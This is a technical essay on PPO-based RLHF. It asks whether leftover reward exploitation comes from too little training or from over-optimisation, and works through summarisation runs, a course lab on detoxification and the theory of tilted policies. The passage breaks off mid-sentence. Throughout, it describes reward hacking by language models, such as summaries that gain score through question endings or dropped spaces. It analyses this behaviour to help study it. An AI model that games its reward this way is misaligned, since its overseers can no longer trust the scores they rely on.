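# Does too little PPO training explain leftover reward exploitation in RLHF? Telling under-training from over-optimisation

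## How PPO uses a reward model, and what "too few epochs" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good response but people can say which of two responses they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. In the classic form of RLHF, that algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

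The reward model only estimates what people want, so some behaviours score well without being good. A summary may gain points for length, or an answer for flattering the user. The language model often still shows such behaviour when training ends. One common explanation is that training stopped too early ("too few epochs"). Another is that it went on too long against a flawed reward. These explanations call for opposite remedies, and choosing the wrong one makes the model worse.

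### From preferences to a reward

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts and reports nearly every setting. Its pipeline has the usual three steps.

A pretrained language model first goes through supervised training, in which it learns to imitate summaries that people wrote by predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then keep two copies of the resulting model. They continue training one, called the policy, and freeze the other, called the reference policy, so they can measure how far the policy drifts from it.

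Next comes the reward model. Labellers look at pairs of summaries of the same post and mark the better one. The reward model starts as another copy of the supervised model, with a new output layer that produces a single number, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the post, $y_c$ the chosen summary, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Only the gap between the two scores matters, and a gap of one point amounts to a prediction that labellers will choose the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time. The score is the proxy reward. The quality people actually want is the true reward, and the two come apart fairly often: on held-out comparisons, many of them from sources unlike the training data, the reward models of Huang and colleagues matched the labellers' choice 63% of the time with 1 billion parameters and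 69% with 6.9 billion.

PPO comes last, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

that is, the expected proxy reward of the policy's own responses, minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of the policy $\pi_\theta$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL is the average, over responses from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference policy does. In natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At a KL of 10 nats a typical response is some 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the summarisation run, those 10 nats cost half a point of reward. A behaviour that needs 10 nats of drift and earns more than half a point is therefore worth acquiring as far as this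 objective goes, whether or not any reader would want it. The true reward appears nowhere in the formula.

### One PPO step

Each PPO step samples a batch of responses, scores them and updates the policy on them. In the summarisation run, each step starts with 512 posts, and the policy writes one summary of at most 53 tokens for each. The reward model scores each finished summary at its final token. A summary without an end-of-text token gets a fixed score of −1 instead, because the reward model was trained to score only finished text. The program then subtracts the KL penalty at each token.

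PPO also uses a value model, a network that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward the summary earned minus the value model's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Because the advantage is relative to the predicted reward, a summary that scores 2 has a positive advantage while the policy usually scores 1 on that post, but a negative one once the policy usually scores 3.

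Sampling is expensive, so PPO makes several gradient updates on each batch. After the first update, though, the batch comes from a policy that no longer quite exists. PPO keeps track of this through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ the text before it and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio is 1 at the first update and moves away from 1 afterwards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

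$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

with $A_t$ the advantage and $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. Take a token to which the old policy gave a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability as far as 0.12 and goes flat beyond it. If the advantage is negative, the objective goes flat below 0.08. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. Where a token has already moved too far in the useful direction the gradient vanishes, and where it has moved in the wrong direction the full gradient remains and pulls it back. Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result on each task. Repeated updates with no limit averaged −0.39, and clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82.

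After the updates on a batch, the new policy becomes the old one, and clipping is measured from there. Clipping therefore restrains how far the policy moves in each PPO step, but not how far it moves over the whole run. A token whose probability grows by 20% per step goes from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 34 steps. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with its starting point. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that many language-model runs make just one gradient update per batch. The ratio is then always exactly 1, so clipping never acts and the KL penalty is the main restraint left.

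### Five lengths under one word

A PPO run has at least five lengths, and people use "epochs" loosely for several of them:

- sampled responses: how many responses the policy writes over the whole run
- prompt epochs: how many times the run passes through the set of training prompts
- PPO steps: how many batches it samples, scores and learns from
- inner epochs: how many passes of gradient updates it makes over each batch
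- gradient updates: how many times the weights change

The settings table in Huang and colleagues uses the word in two senses. It gives the length of the run as a million "episodes" (single responses) or about 8.56 epochs, meaning prompt epochs. Further down it gives 4 as the number of update iterations "per epoch", and there the 4 counts inner epochs. From the table's numbers the rest follows:

- 1,000,000 responses ÷ 116,722 prompts ≈ 8.6 prompt epochs
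- 1,000,000 responses ÷ 512 per batch ≈ 1,953 PPO steps
- 4 inner epochs × 1 minibatch (each batch stays whole) = 4 gradient updates per PPO step
- 1,953 PPO steps × 4 ≈ 7,800 gradient updates

Someone who thinks this run had too few epochs could double them in two quite different ways. Raising the inner epochs from four to eight gives about 15,600 gradient updates on the same million responses. Raising the prompt epochs from 8.6 to 17 gives about the same number of updates, but on two million responses, half of them written by a policy trained further than any in the original run.

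Published runs vary a good deal in size and in how many times they go over each batch. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a run with 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, which splits each batch into eight minibatches and goes over it once (a single inner epoch). *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) describes a much smaller run that splits each batch into 16 minibatches and goes over it four times.

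| | Summarisation run | InstructGPT | Synthetic-feedback run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | 1,000,000 | 256,000 | 80,000 |
| Prompt epochs | 8.6 | 8.2 | 4 |
| PPO steps (batches of 512) | 1,953 | 500 | 156 |
| Inner epochs | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Gradient updates | about 7,800 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The synthetic-feedback run has the most gradient updates and the fewest responses, less than a tenth of the summarisation run's. Whether it is the longest or the shortest of the three depends entirely on which row one reads. (Nor is a gradient update a fixed unit: those 10,000 updates each used 32 responses, against 512 in the summarisation run.)

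Terminology also varies between software libraries. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) follows the naming of OpenRLHF, a widely used training library, and lists a run with 4 "episodes" and 1 "epoch". In Huang and colleagues' usage, four episodes would be four responses, so "episode" must mean something else here, most likely a pass through the prompts. Advice to "train for more epochs" can therefore mean different things in different codebases.

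For exploits, the most important distinction is probably between new responses and reused ones, because a policy can only reinforce behaviour that it has sampled. If a behaviour initially appears once in a million responses, a run of 80,000 responses will most likely never sample it, however many inner epochs it uses. More inner epochs fit the policy more closely to the same responses, within the limits of clipping. They also add updates per batch, and too many of these can spoil a run of any length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), responses shrank and mathematics scores fell with 512 prompts per batch and minibatches of 32, while training stayed stable with a batch of 64 and a single minibatch. That work used a PPO variant to train on mathematics, not against a model of human preferences, so it is only weak evidence about exploits.

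"Too few epochs" is therefore worth testing as a claim about PPO steps, namely that the same policy, with the same reward and settings, would have done better after more rounds of sampling, scoring and updating. But the summarisation run had a linear learning-rate schedule, which in its usual form shrinks the updates to nothing by the last step, so the policy would stop changing even if it had more to learn.

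Step counts also aren't comparable between runs with different KL penalties. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that a policy may need more steps to reach the same point under a higher penalty. The coefficients in use differ widely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) settled on 0.001, a fiftieth of the value in the summarisation run, although the comparison is rough because reward models differ in scale. The same paper used 1, 2 or 4 inner epochs depending on the experiment, so an outsider can learn very little from a step count without knowing both settings.

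### Two claims that sound alike

Suppose a reward model gives extra points to summaries that end in a question, whether or not the post asked one. The exploit share is the fraction of responses that earn reward through this unwanted habit, and any share above zero at the end of training is residual exploitation. If the share ends at 20%, someone might say the model needed more PPO training, which could mean either of two things.

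The removal claim and the partial-learning claim both explain the exploit's presence in 20% of summaries by a short training run. Under the removal claim, PPO was reducing the exploit when training stopped, so more steps would lower that share. Under the partial-learning claim, the policy was still learning the exploit, so more steps would raise it.

Further PPO training can remove the habit of ending on a question, even though the reward model stays fixed and still rewards it, because the advantage measures a summary's score relative to the value model's prediction. Suppose ending on a question is an easy way to raise a poor summary's score from 1 to 2. Early in training, this gives a positive advantage, so PPO makes such endings more likely. Later, the policy learns to fit the important facts into its 53 tokens, which scores 3 but leaves no room for the question. The value model now predicts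 3, so a question-ending summary that scores 2 has a negative advantage, and PPO makes such endings less likely.

This works only if the exploit competes with good behaviour. If a summary has room for both, and the question adds half a point to any summary, good or bad, then a good summary scores higher with the question than without it. Each further training step pushes the policy towards adding the question, until nearly all summaries have one or the KL penalty outweighs the reward from adding it to the rest. Whether more training is likely to remove a particular exploit therefore depends on whether the reward model scores some better response higher than the exploiting one, and whether the policy can find that response. If the exploit simply adds to the score, there is little reason to expect more training to remove it.

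The partial-learning claim is easier to believe on general grounds, since PPO is gradual and a habit rising from 1% to 90% must pass through 20%. But it is an odd defence of longer training, because it implies that the optimiser had not finished and that finishing would have made the habit more common.

### Why it takes two slopes

Whether the exploit share rises or falls with further training steps distinguishes the claims. A single checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy at one point in training) cannot show this, because a share of 20% could have fallen from 40% or risen from 5%. The direction does not settle whether to keep training, because an exploit can spread while the model as a whole improves.

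Write $e$ for the exploit share, $g_x$ for the average true reward of exploiting responses and $g_c$ for that of the rest. The true reward of the policy is then

$$G = e\,g_x + (1-e)\,g_c$$

In a hypothetical PPO run, exploiting summaries are always worth 0.20 on an arbitrary scale. At the first checkpoint, 10% of summaries exploit and the others are worth 0.60, so $G$ is 0.56. At the second, 15% exploit, but the others have improved to 0.70, so $G$ rises to about 0.63. At the third, 35% exploit and the others have improved only to 0.71, so $G$ falls to 0.53. The exploit share rose over both intervals, but stopping at the first checkpoint would have missed a real improvement, whereas training past the second did harm.

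So a diagnosis requires measuring how the exploit share and the true reward change with further training on the same reward. A policy is under-trained if more steps would still raise the true reward. It is over-optimised if more steps raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, typically after a period in which both rose.

| Exploit share with more steps | True reward with more steps | Diagnosis |
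|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Under-training, and the removal claim is right |
| Rises | Rises | Under-training, with the peak of the true reward still ahead; the exploit is spreading |
| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation |
| Flat | Flat | A converged run; the fault lies in the reward or the penalty |
| Falls | Falls | An exploit that nobody is counting, or collapse |

The partial-learning claim fits two of these rows, but a developer should respond to them differently. If exploitation and true reward are both rising, the developer may reasonably continue training for a while, knowing that the exploitation will get worse and that gains elsewhere must outweigh it. If exploitation is rising while true reward is falling, the time to stop has already passed, even though the policy is still only part of the way to full exploitation.

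Two flat slopes mean that the objective has reached a balance, where any reward gained from more exploitation is offset by a larger KL penalty. Further steps won't change the exploit share, so the options are a better reward model or a different $\beta$. A developer should first check that the learning rate had not decayed too far, since that produces the same flat lines.

When both fall, the proxy reward helps to tell the cases apart. If it is still rising, the policy has found another way to increase it. For example, the question endings may disappear because the policy now pads its summaries with something the reward model scores even higher. If the proxy reward is falling too, the optimisation itself has broken down, and the quality of the reward is irrelevant.

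Measuring the slopes requires checkpoints along a run and an independent estimate of the true reward. Published results often give only the end of the run, which makes them hard to place in the table. For example, two of the 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues ended at KLs of about 50 and 85 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty on the larger figure is 4.25 points, yet the penalised objective still came out higher, so the policy's behaviour must have added more than that to the reward model's score. The policy was writing summaries without spaces between the words. GPT-3.5, as judge, chose these two policies' summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

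Huang and colleagues call this over-optimisation, which seems right. But final scores do not show when the true reward began to fall, or whether it was still falling at the last step. It is also unclear how much it rose first, since the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons to begin with. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed on 77%, and the best policy of that size beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. That policy had also trained for a million responses, with the same number of inner epochs and the same $\beta$.

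## Case reports from a course exercise where learners blamed too few epochs

The online course Generative AI with Large Language Models, from DeepLearning.AI and Amazon Web Services, has a lab in which learners use PPO to make a small model's summaries less toxic. Many found that toxicity stayed the same or went up. On the course forum, several blamed too few epochs. Some also thought their odd summaries were a result of reward hacking, which means earning proxy reward through behaviour nobody wants. Forum posts are weak evidence, but the lab is small enough that many of the learners' guesses can be checked with arithmetic.

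### The exercise

*Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023) includes the notebook with all its output. The policy is FLAN-T5-base, which has about 250 million parameters and can already summarise dialogues. PPO changes only the added weights, which make up 1.4% of the total. The prompts are everyday conversations of 200 to 1,000 characters about lost luggage, hats or a disappointing restaurant.

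The reward comes from Meta's hate-speech classifier, which gives any text two raw scores (logits), one for "hate" and one for "not hate". PPO maximises the not-hate logit. A sentence saying that someone didn't like a movie scores 3.11, and one calling the movie "terrible, dumb and stupid" scores −0.69.

The run lasts 10 PPO steps with a batch size of 16, so the policy generates 160 summaries, covering 2% of the 8,017 training dialogues. With four minibatches per batch and one inner epoch, this makes 40 gradient updates. The synthetic-feedback run had the fewest responses of the three runs compared earlier, but still 500 times as many as this one.

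The notebook's `ppo_epochs` setting counts inner epochs, which reuse summaries the model has already generated, so a learner who wanted new summaries would have to raise the cap on PPO steps instead. Fernando's ten steps took fifteen and a half minutes. At that pace, one pass through the training dialogues would take about 13 hours.

The notebook measures toxicity by sampling one summary for each of 11 test dialogues and averaging the classifier's probability of "hate". It uses the same dialogues before and after training. The code sets the sample count to 10, but its loop counts from zero and stops one iteration late, which adds the eleventh.

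### Results in both directions

In *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, Chris reported that mean toxicity had risen from 0.0270 to 0.0441 and asked what had gone wrong. A second learner in the thread saw it rise from 0.0183 to 0.0286. Course staff replied that some learners had got the expected result, that others had done much better after re-running the lab, and that randomness might play a part. In Fernando's run, it rose from 0.0297 to 0.0434. Another published copy with the same training settings, *fine tune flan T5 gen ai rlhf ppo* (2023), ended 74% worse than it began.

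The fullest version of the training-length explanation is in the thread *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*. One learner there thought that a short run on a subset of the data gives erratic results, and that more data and epochs would give "correct" ones every time. The learner added, "But this is just a guess." Two others agreed that the short run was to blame, and one of them also blamed the harmless language of the dialogues. In the thread *Lab 3*, where toxicity had risen by 56%, the advice was to train on the entire dataset.

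Other learners saw toxicity fall. A reply in *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* reports a drop from 0.0420 to 0.0179. In *Feedback on Lab 3*, Ryan describes running the lab twice. The first run improved toxicity by 20%, but the second raised it from 0.0249 to 0.0421. After the second run, Ryan also tried a toxic prompt, and the trained model seemed to repeat the prompt's offensive words more often than the reference policy did, though the post gives no counts.

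Six of these results come with standard deviations (SD), which allow a rough significance check:

| Report | Before (SD) | After (SD) | Change | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris | 0.0270 (0.0362) | 0.0441 (0.0596) | +0.017 | 0.8 |
| Reply to Chris | 0.0183 (0.0240) | 0.0286 (0.0344) | +0.010 | 0.8 |
| Fernando | 0.0297 (0.0336) | 0.0434 (0.0658) | +0.014 | 0.6 |
| Ryan, second run | 0.0249 (0.0310) | 0.0421 (0.0483) | +0.017 | 1.0 |
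| A learner in *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification* | 0.0355 (0.0345) | 0.0305 (0.0432) | −0.005 | 0.3 |
| *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* | 0.0420 (0.0622) | 0.0179 (0.0181) | −0.024 | 1.2 |

### What eleven dialogues can detect

The last column assumes 11 test items in every run. Chris's progress bar reads "11it", which fits the code. The standard error of the difference in that run is

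$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0362^2 + 0.0596^2}{11}} \approx 0.021$$

and the rise of 0.017 is about 0.8 of it. By the usual convention a difference needs to reach about 2 standard errors before anyone treats it as more than chance. No result in the table gets there, and the largest change of the six is an improvement.

This calculation treats the two sets of scores as independent, but they share the same dialogues, so it probably overstates the noise. Comparing scores dialogue by dialogue would be more precise, but the posts give only averages. The starting scores offer another check. Everyone begins with the same trained summariser and the same test dialogues, so the "before" figures should differ only because the model samples its summaries at random. They range from 0.0183 to 0.0470, which Pablo reported in *Potential Review Needed for Notebook Lab 3*. Across the nine starting scores that learners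 and Fernando posted, the standard deviation is about 0.009, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.013 for the difference between two readings of an unchanged model. Chris's rise is 1.4 times that, and the drop from 0.0420 is 1.9 times. Even by this more precise estimate, resampling could produce these changes without any training.

The table also has the pattern one would expect from noise. The four runs that got worse all started below 0.030, and the two that improved started above 0.035. An unusually low first reading tends to be followed by a higher one, whatever happens in between. (The pattern isn't perfect: the thread on increased toxicity opens with a rise from 0.0378 to 0.0430.)

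A test that could see a modest effect would have to be much larger. To detect a change of 0.01 when scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of dialogues needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.05^2}{0.01^2} \approx 390$$

With 11 dialogues per model and the same spread, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 0.06, roughly twice the average starting score. At the speed of Chris's evaluation, 390 summaries would take about 14 minutes per model, so fixing the evaluation would have taken less time than fixing the training run.

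The under-training guess could still be right, since forty small updates may well leave the model almost unchanged. But an almost unchanged model should be about as toxic as before, so short training would explain a lack of improvement but not a real rise in toxicity. If there was no real rise, we only need to explain why the improvement promised in the lab didn't appear.

The forum can't settle that, partly because learners whose model became less toxic, as promised, have little reason to start a thread. Counting the threads would therefore overstate how often toxicity rose. No one in these threads reports a longer run either. One learner planned to try the lab at home with better settings, but the thread contains no result.

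### The same classifier sets the reward and the score

As Fernando notes, the toxicity scores are the reward model's probabilities for "hate". In the notebook's examples the two logits move in opposite directions, so text that earns more reward also gets a lower toxicity score. The reward and the toxicity score are both computed on the dialogue and summary together, so part of each comes from the dialogue, which PPO can't change.

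If one of the reported rises in toxicity were real, the policy would most likely be earning less proxy reward on the test dialogues than before training. That drop would rule out over-optimisation and would look more like failed optimisation, such as a bug, an unstable update, or something the policy learned from 160 training summaries that doesn't carry over to new dialogues. However, toxicity is an average of probabilities and the reward an average of logits, so a few very toxic summaries can raise mean toxicity while the mean reward holds steady.

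Fernando's output includes the rewards for summaries of 20 test dialogues, with one summary of each sampled from the old model and one from the new. The 20 include the 11 dialogues on which toxicity had just risen by 46%. The reward went up for 8 dialogues and down for 12, and its mean rose from 1.98 to 2.00, a gain of about a third of its standard error. These figures look like two readings of nearly the same model and don't support the "significant difference" that Fernando sees in the rewards.

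### Were the odd summaries reward hacking?

In *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results*, a learner picked out two strange summaries, suspected that the KL penalty had failed to prevent reward hacking, and guessed that the cause was "not enough epochs", which is the removal claim. A reply agreed that it looked like reward hacking but attributed the summaries to data that wasn't toxic to begin with.

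slopez, in *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, reached a similar suspicion from a run in which toxicity fell by 10%. The example there is the pair of summaries with the largest gain in reward, about 0.6. The untrained model had written that Alice "brought her money" and couldn't see her sick mother. After PPO the summary said that Alice couldn't visit Mrs. Brown because her mother was ill, then added that she didn't want to. To slopez, the model had mostly learned to play the classifier.

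Both examples suffer from selection bias. The notebook sorts its comparisons by gain in reward, so the top rows show large gains even when the average gain is zero. In Fernando's list, the changes in reward range from +0.83 to −0.59. The learner with the wonky summaries took both suspect cases from the first few rows, and slopez took the first row. In slopez's pair, the trained model's summary is arguably better anyway, since Alice does cancel a visit because her mother is ill.

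Odd summaries also appeared before PPO. In Fernando's output, the model before PPO summarises a conversation about hats by suggesting that someone "might consider a pig for Amanda". The notebook lets the model sample any token, however unlikely, and a model this small produces a fair amount of nonsense that way. A habit counts as an exploit only if it became more common with training and raised the reward, and no one in the threads counted how often any habit occurred.

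The KL log doesn't support the diagnosis either. Fernando's run logged a KL of 29 at the first PPO step and 24 at the tenth. At the first step the policy is still a copy of the reference policy, so the KL should be close to zero. Most of it must come from something other than learned drift, perhaps dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) acting in one copy and not the other. The mean return, which includes the KL penalty, is lowest in the batches where the KL is highest. If the penalty was largely noise, it may have obscured much of the classifier's reward signal, and running the same code for longer would be a poor test of under-training until someone found the cause of the high KL.

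The reward does leave room for exploitation. The classifier doesn't check whether a summary is accurate, so a policy could gain by turning a quarrel into a friendly chat. The classifier also makes plain mistakes. When Pablo tried the course video's example of toxic text, it received a reward of 4.70, well above the 3.11 for the mild remark about the movie. A policy that trained long enough might learn to exploit these flaws. Further training would be unlikely to correct this, since the reward gives an accurate summary no advantage over a pleasant, false one. If anything, more epochs would probably make reward hacking worse in this lab.

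### The same classifier with more toxic prompts

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, an example for the TRL reinforcement-learning library that the lab also uses, describes a more serious attempt with the same reward. The team trained three models on sentence openings from the internet, keeping only openings with a toxicity above 0.3 so that the models would produce more toxic text to learn from. They then tested the models on 400 prompts labelled "toxic" in a different dataset.

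| Model | Before (SD) | After (SD) | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 (0.300) | 0.115 (0.251) | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 (0.318) | 0.092 (0.210) | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 (0.303) | 0.151 (0.280) | 0.9 |

The two smaller models improved by more than chance would easily explain. PPO can therefore lower this classifier's toxicity score when there is toxicity to remove and the test is large enough to detect the drop. The starting scores are five or six times those in the course lab.

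The guide's runs were probably much longer than ten steps, but it gives no step count. It also differs from the lab in the models, task, prompts and test size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length. To improve the largest model's weak result, the team suggested larger minibatches and letting PPO change more of the layers, but did not suggest more steps.

The toxicity scores that fell are also only a proxy. TRL's example computes them with a standard metric whose default classifier also supplied the reward, so the improvement shows that PPO raised what it was maximising. It doesn't show whether readers would have found the text less toxic, or any good. Hugging Face warns that toxicity classifiers have known biases and that the output may become less diverse, and recommends that future work check for both before anyone uses such models.

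## What theory predicts when optimisation continues

Nobody in the course threads reported a longer run, so we can't tell from the threads what more training would have done. But the penalised objective that PPO maximises has an exact solution, which we can use to calculate what happens to an exploit, in an idealised case, as optimisation against the same reward grows stronger.

### The policy PPO aims for

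Take a single prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the proxy reward of response $y$. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, the inverse of the KL penalty's coefficient, so that a weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{\lambda r(y')}$$

That is, multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{\lambda r}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The usual name for this is an exponential tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof, which rewrites the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$:

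$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log Z_\lambda - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$ and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy is the only maximiser.

At $\lambda = 0$ the tilted policy is the reference policy. As $\lambda$ grows, each tilted policy gives the highest proxy reward available at its level of KL, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this trade-off as the target of many reinforcement-learning methods. The summarisation run of Huang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, so it had a target of $\lambda = 20$.

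Differentiating the formula shows which responses gain as $\lambda$ rises:

$$\frac{d\,\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r_\lambda\big]$$

where $\bar r_\lambda$ is the policy's current mean proxy reward. A response gains share exactly when its proxy reward exceeds that mean. The same holds for a type of response, such as summaries that end in a question, if $r(y)$ is the average score of that type.

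The mean proxy reward keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy. A response with a middling score can therefore become more likely at first and less likely later, once the mean has passed its score. So further optimisation removes an exploit only if the policy can reach a mean score above the exploit's. This requires a better-scoring response that the policy can find and a KL penalty weak enough to let the policy move towards it.

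The closing question that adds half a point to any summary's reward never meets this condition. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's summaries end in a question, regardless of their quality. Tilting multiplies the odds of a closing question by $e^{\lambda/2}$. At $\lambda = 20$ that is a factor of about 22,000, so 99.6% of summaries end in a question.

### An exploit that wins and one that loses

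Suppose a prompt has three types of response. Weak responses make up 70% of what the reference policy writes, and their proxy and true rewards are both 0. Good responses make up 25%, and both of their rewards are 2. The other 5% exploit the reward model and have a true reward of −1.

If the reward model gives the exploit a score of 3, it is the best response available by that measure, and its share can only grow:

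| λ | Exploit share | Good share | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 42% | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 28% | 52% | 1.89 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 58% | 40% | 2.54 | 0.21 |

The mean true reward still rises at first, because good responses also score above the mean and replace weak ones. It peaks at about 0.77 near $\lambda = 0.83$, with the exploit at 23%. A developer who compared only the reference policy with the policy at $\lambda = 1$ would see the mean true reward rise from 0.45 to 0.76 and might reasonably ask for more training, although by then more optimisation lowers it.

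Now let the exploit score 1 instead, and leave everything else alone:

| λ | Exploit share | Good share | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 46% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 5.1% | 69% | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 93% | 1.88 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 98% | 1.98 | 1.96 |

The exploit's share rises until the mean proxy reward reaches 1, just past $\lambda = 0.5$, and then falls. It stays above its level in the reference policy until $\lambda$ is about 1.03. Stopping before then would leave a small increase that further optimisation would have removed, so the removal claim is correct here.

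That increase is only 0.6 of a percentage point, but it can be much larger if good responses are rare at the start. Suppose 90% of responses are weak, 9.9% exploit (proxy 1, true −1) and 0.1% are excellent (proxy 3, true 2). The exploit share rises from 10% to 23% at $\lambda = 1$ and 36% at $\lambda = 2$, then drops to 18% at $\lambda = 3$. The mean true reward starts at −0.10, falls to −0.19 at $\lambda = 1$, recovers to 0.04 at $\lambda = 2$ and reaches 1.29 at $\lambda = 3$. Early in such a run, the exploit share and the proxy reward rise while the true reward falls. This is the pattern of over-optimisation, yet much more optimisation would lower the exploit share and raise the true reward. I suspect this is rare in practice, but it is probably the best theoretical case for attributing leftover exploitation to a short run.

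The covariance between the two rewards governs all three cases. Writing $g(y)$ for the true reward of a response,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r, g)$$

The true reward rises as long as the policy's current responses with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher true rewards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that along a path like this one the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. That is correct for three response types but seems too strong as a general rule. For example, four types could have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, with each type initially much rarer than the one before. The policy then passes through them in order, and its true reward rises, falls and rises again.

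### How closely PPO follows the path

With a fixed $\beta$, more PPO steps bring the policy closer to a single optimum, the tilted policy at $\lambda = 1/\beta$. In the simplest picture, each step without a KL penalty multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$ for some small $\eta$, so $k$ steps reach $\lambda = k\eta$. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives a result of this kind for diffusion models, which people mostly use to generate images. If developers replace the reference model with the newly trained one after every epoch, and each epoch reaches its optimum, the effective $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of epochs and is no longer limited to $1/\beta$.

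PPO follows the tilted path only roughly, partly because it takes gradient steps and can't reweight each response directly. Imagine a policy with one adjustable number per response type, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Gradient ascent changes each number in proportion to the type's share times its advantage, so the numbers for rare types change slowly. In the example where the exploit scores 3, the exploit's share at first grows faster than the good share under tilting (relative rates of 2.35 and 1.35) but more slowly under gradient ascent (0.35 and 0.57). PPO might therefore learn the good responses, which are more common, before the rare exploit. A rare type with a below-average score can even gain share for a while, because the probability that the most common type loses spreads over all the others.

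A language model also does not have a separate parameter for each response, so what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. Neither formula accounts for this.

There is some evidence that a stronger KL penalty has much the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies with PPO under several KL penalties and scored them with a gold reward model, a larger reward model that stands in for the true reward. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. It also did not extend to the proxy reward, which was higher in the penalised runs at the same KL.

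### Noise, and failure outside the training data

Whether the true reward eventually falls depends on the kind of error in the reward model. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Following Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind it, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. The paper's example is choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests, though still better than average. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. With the noise averaging zero, it is

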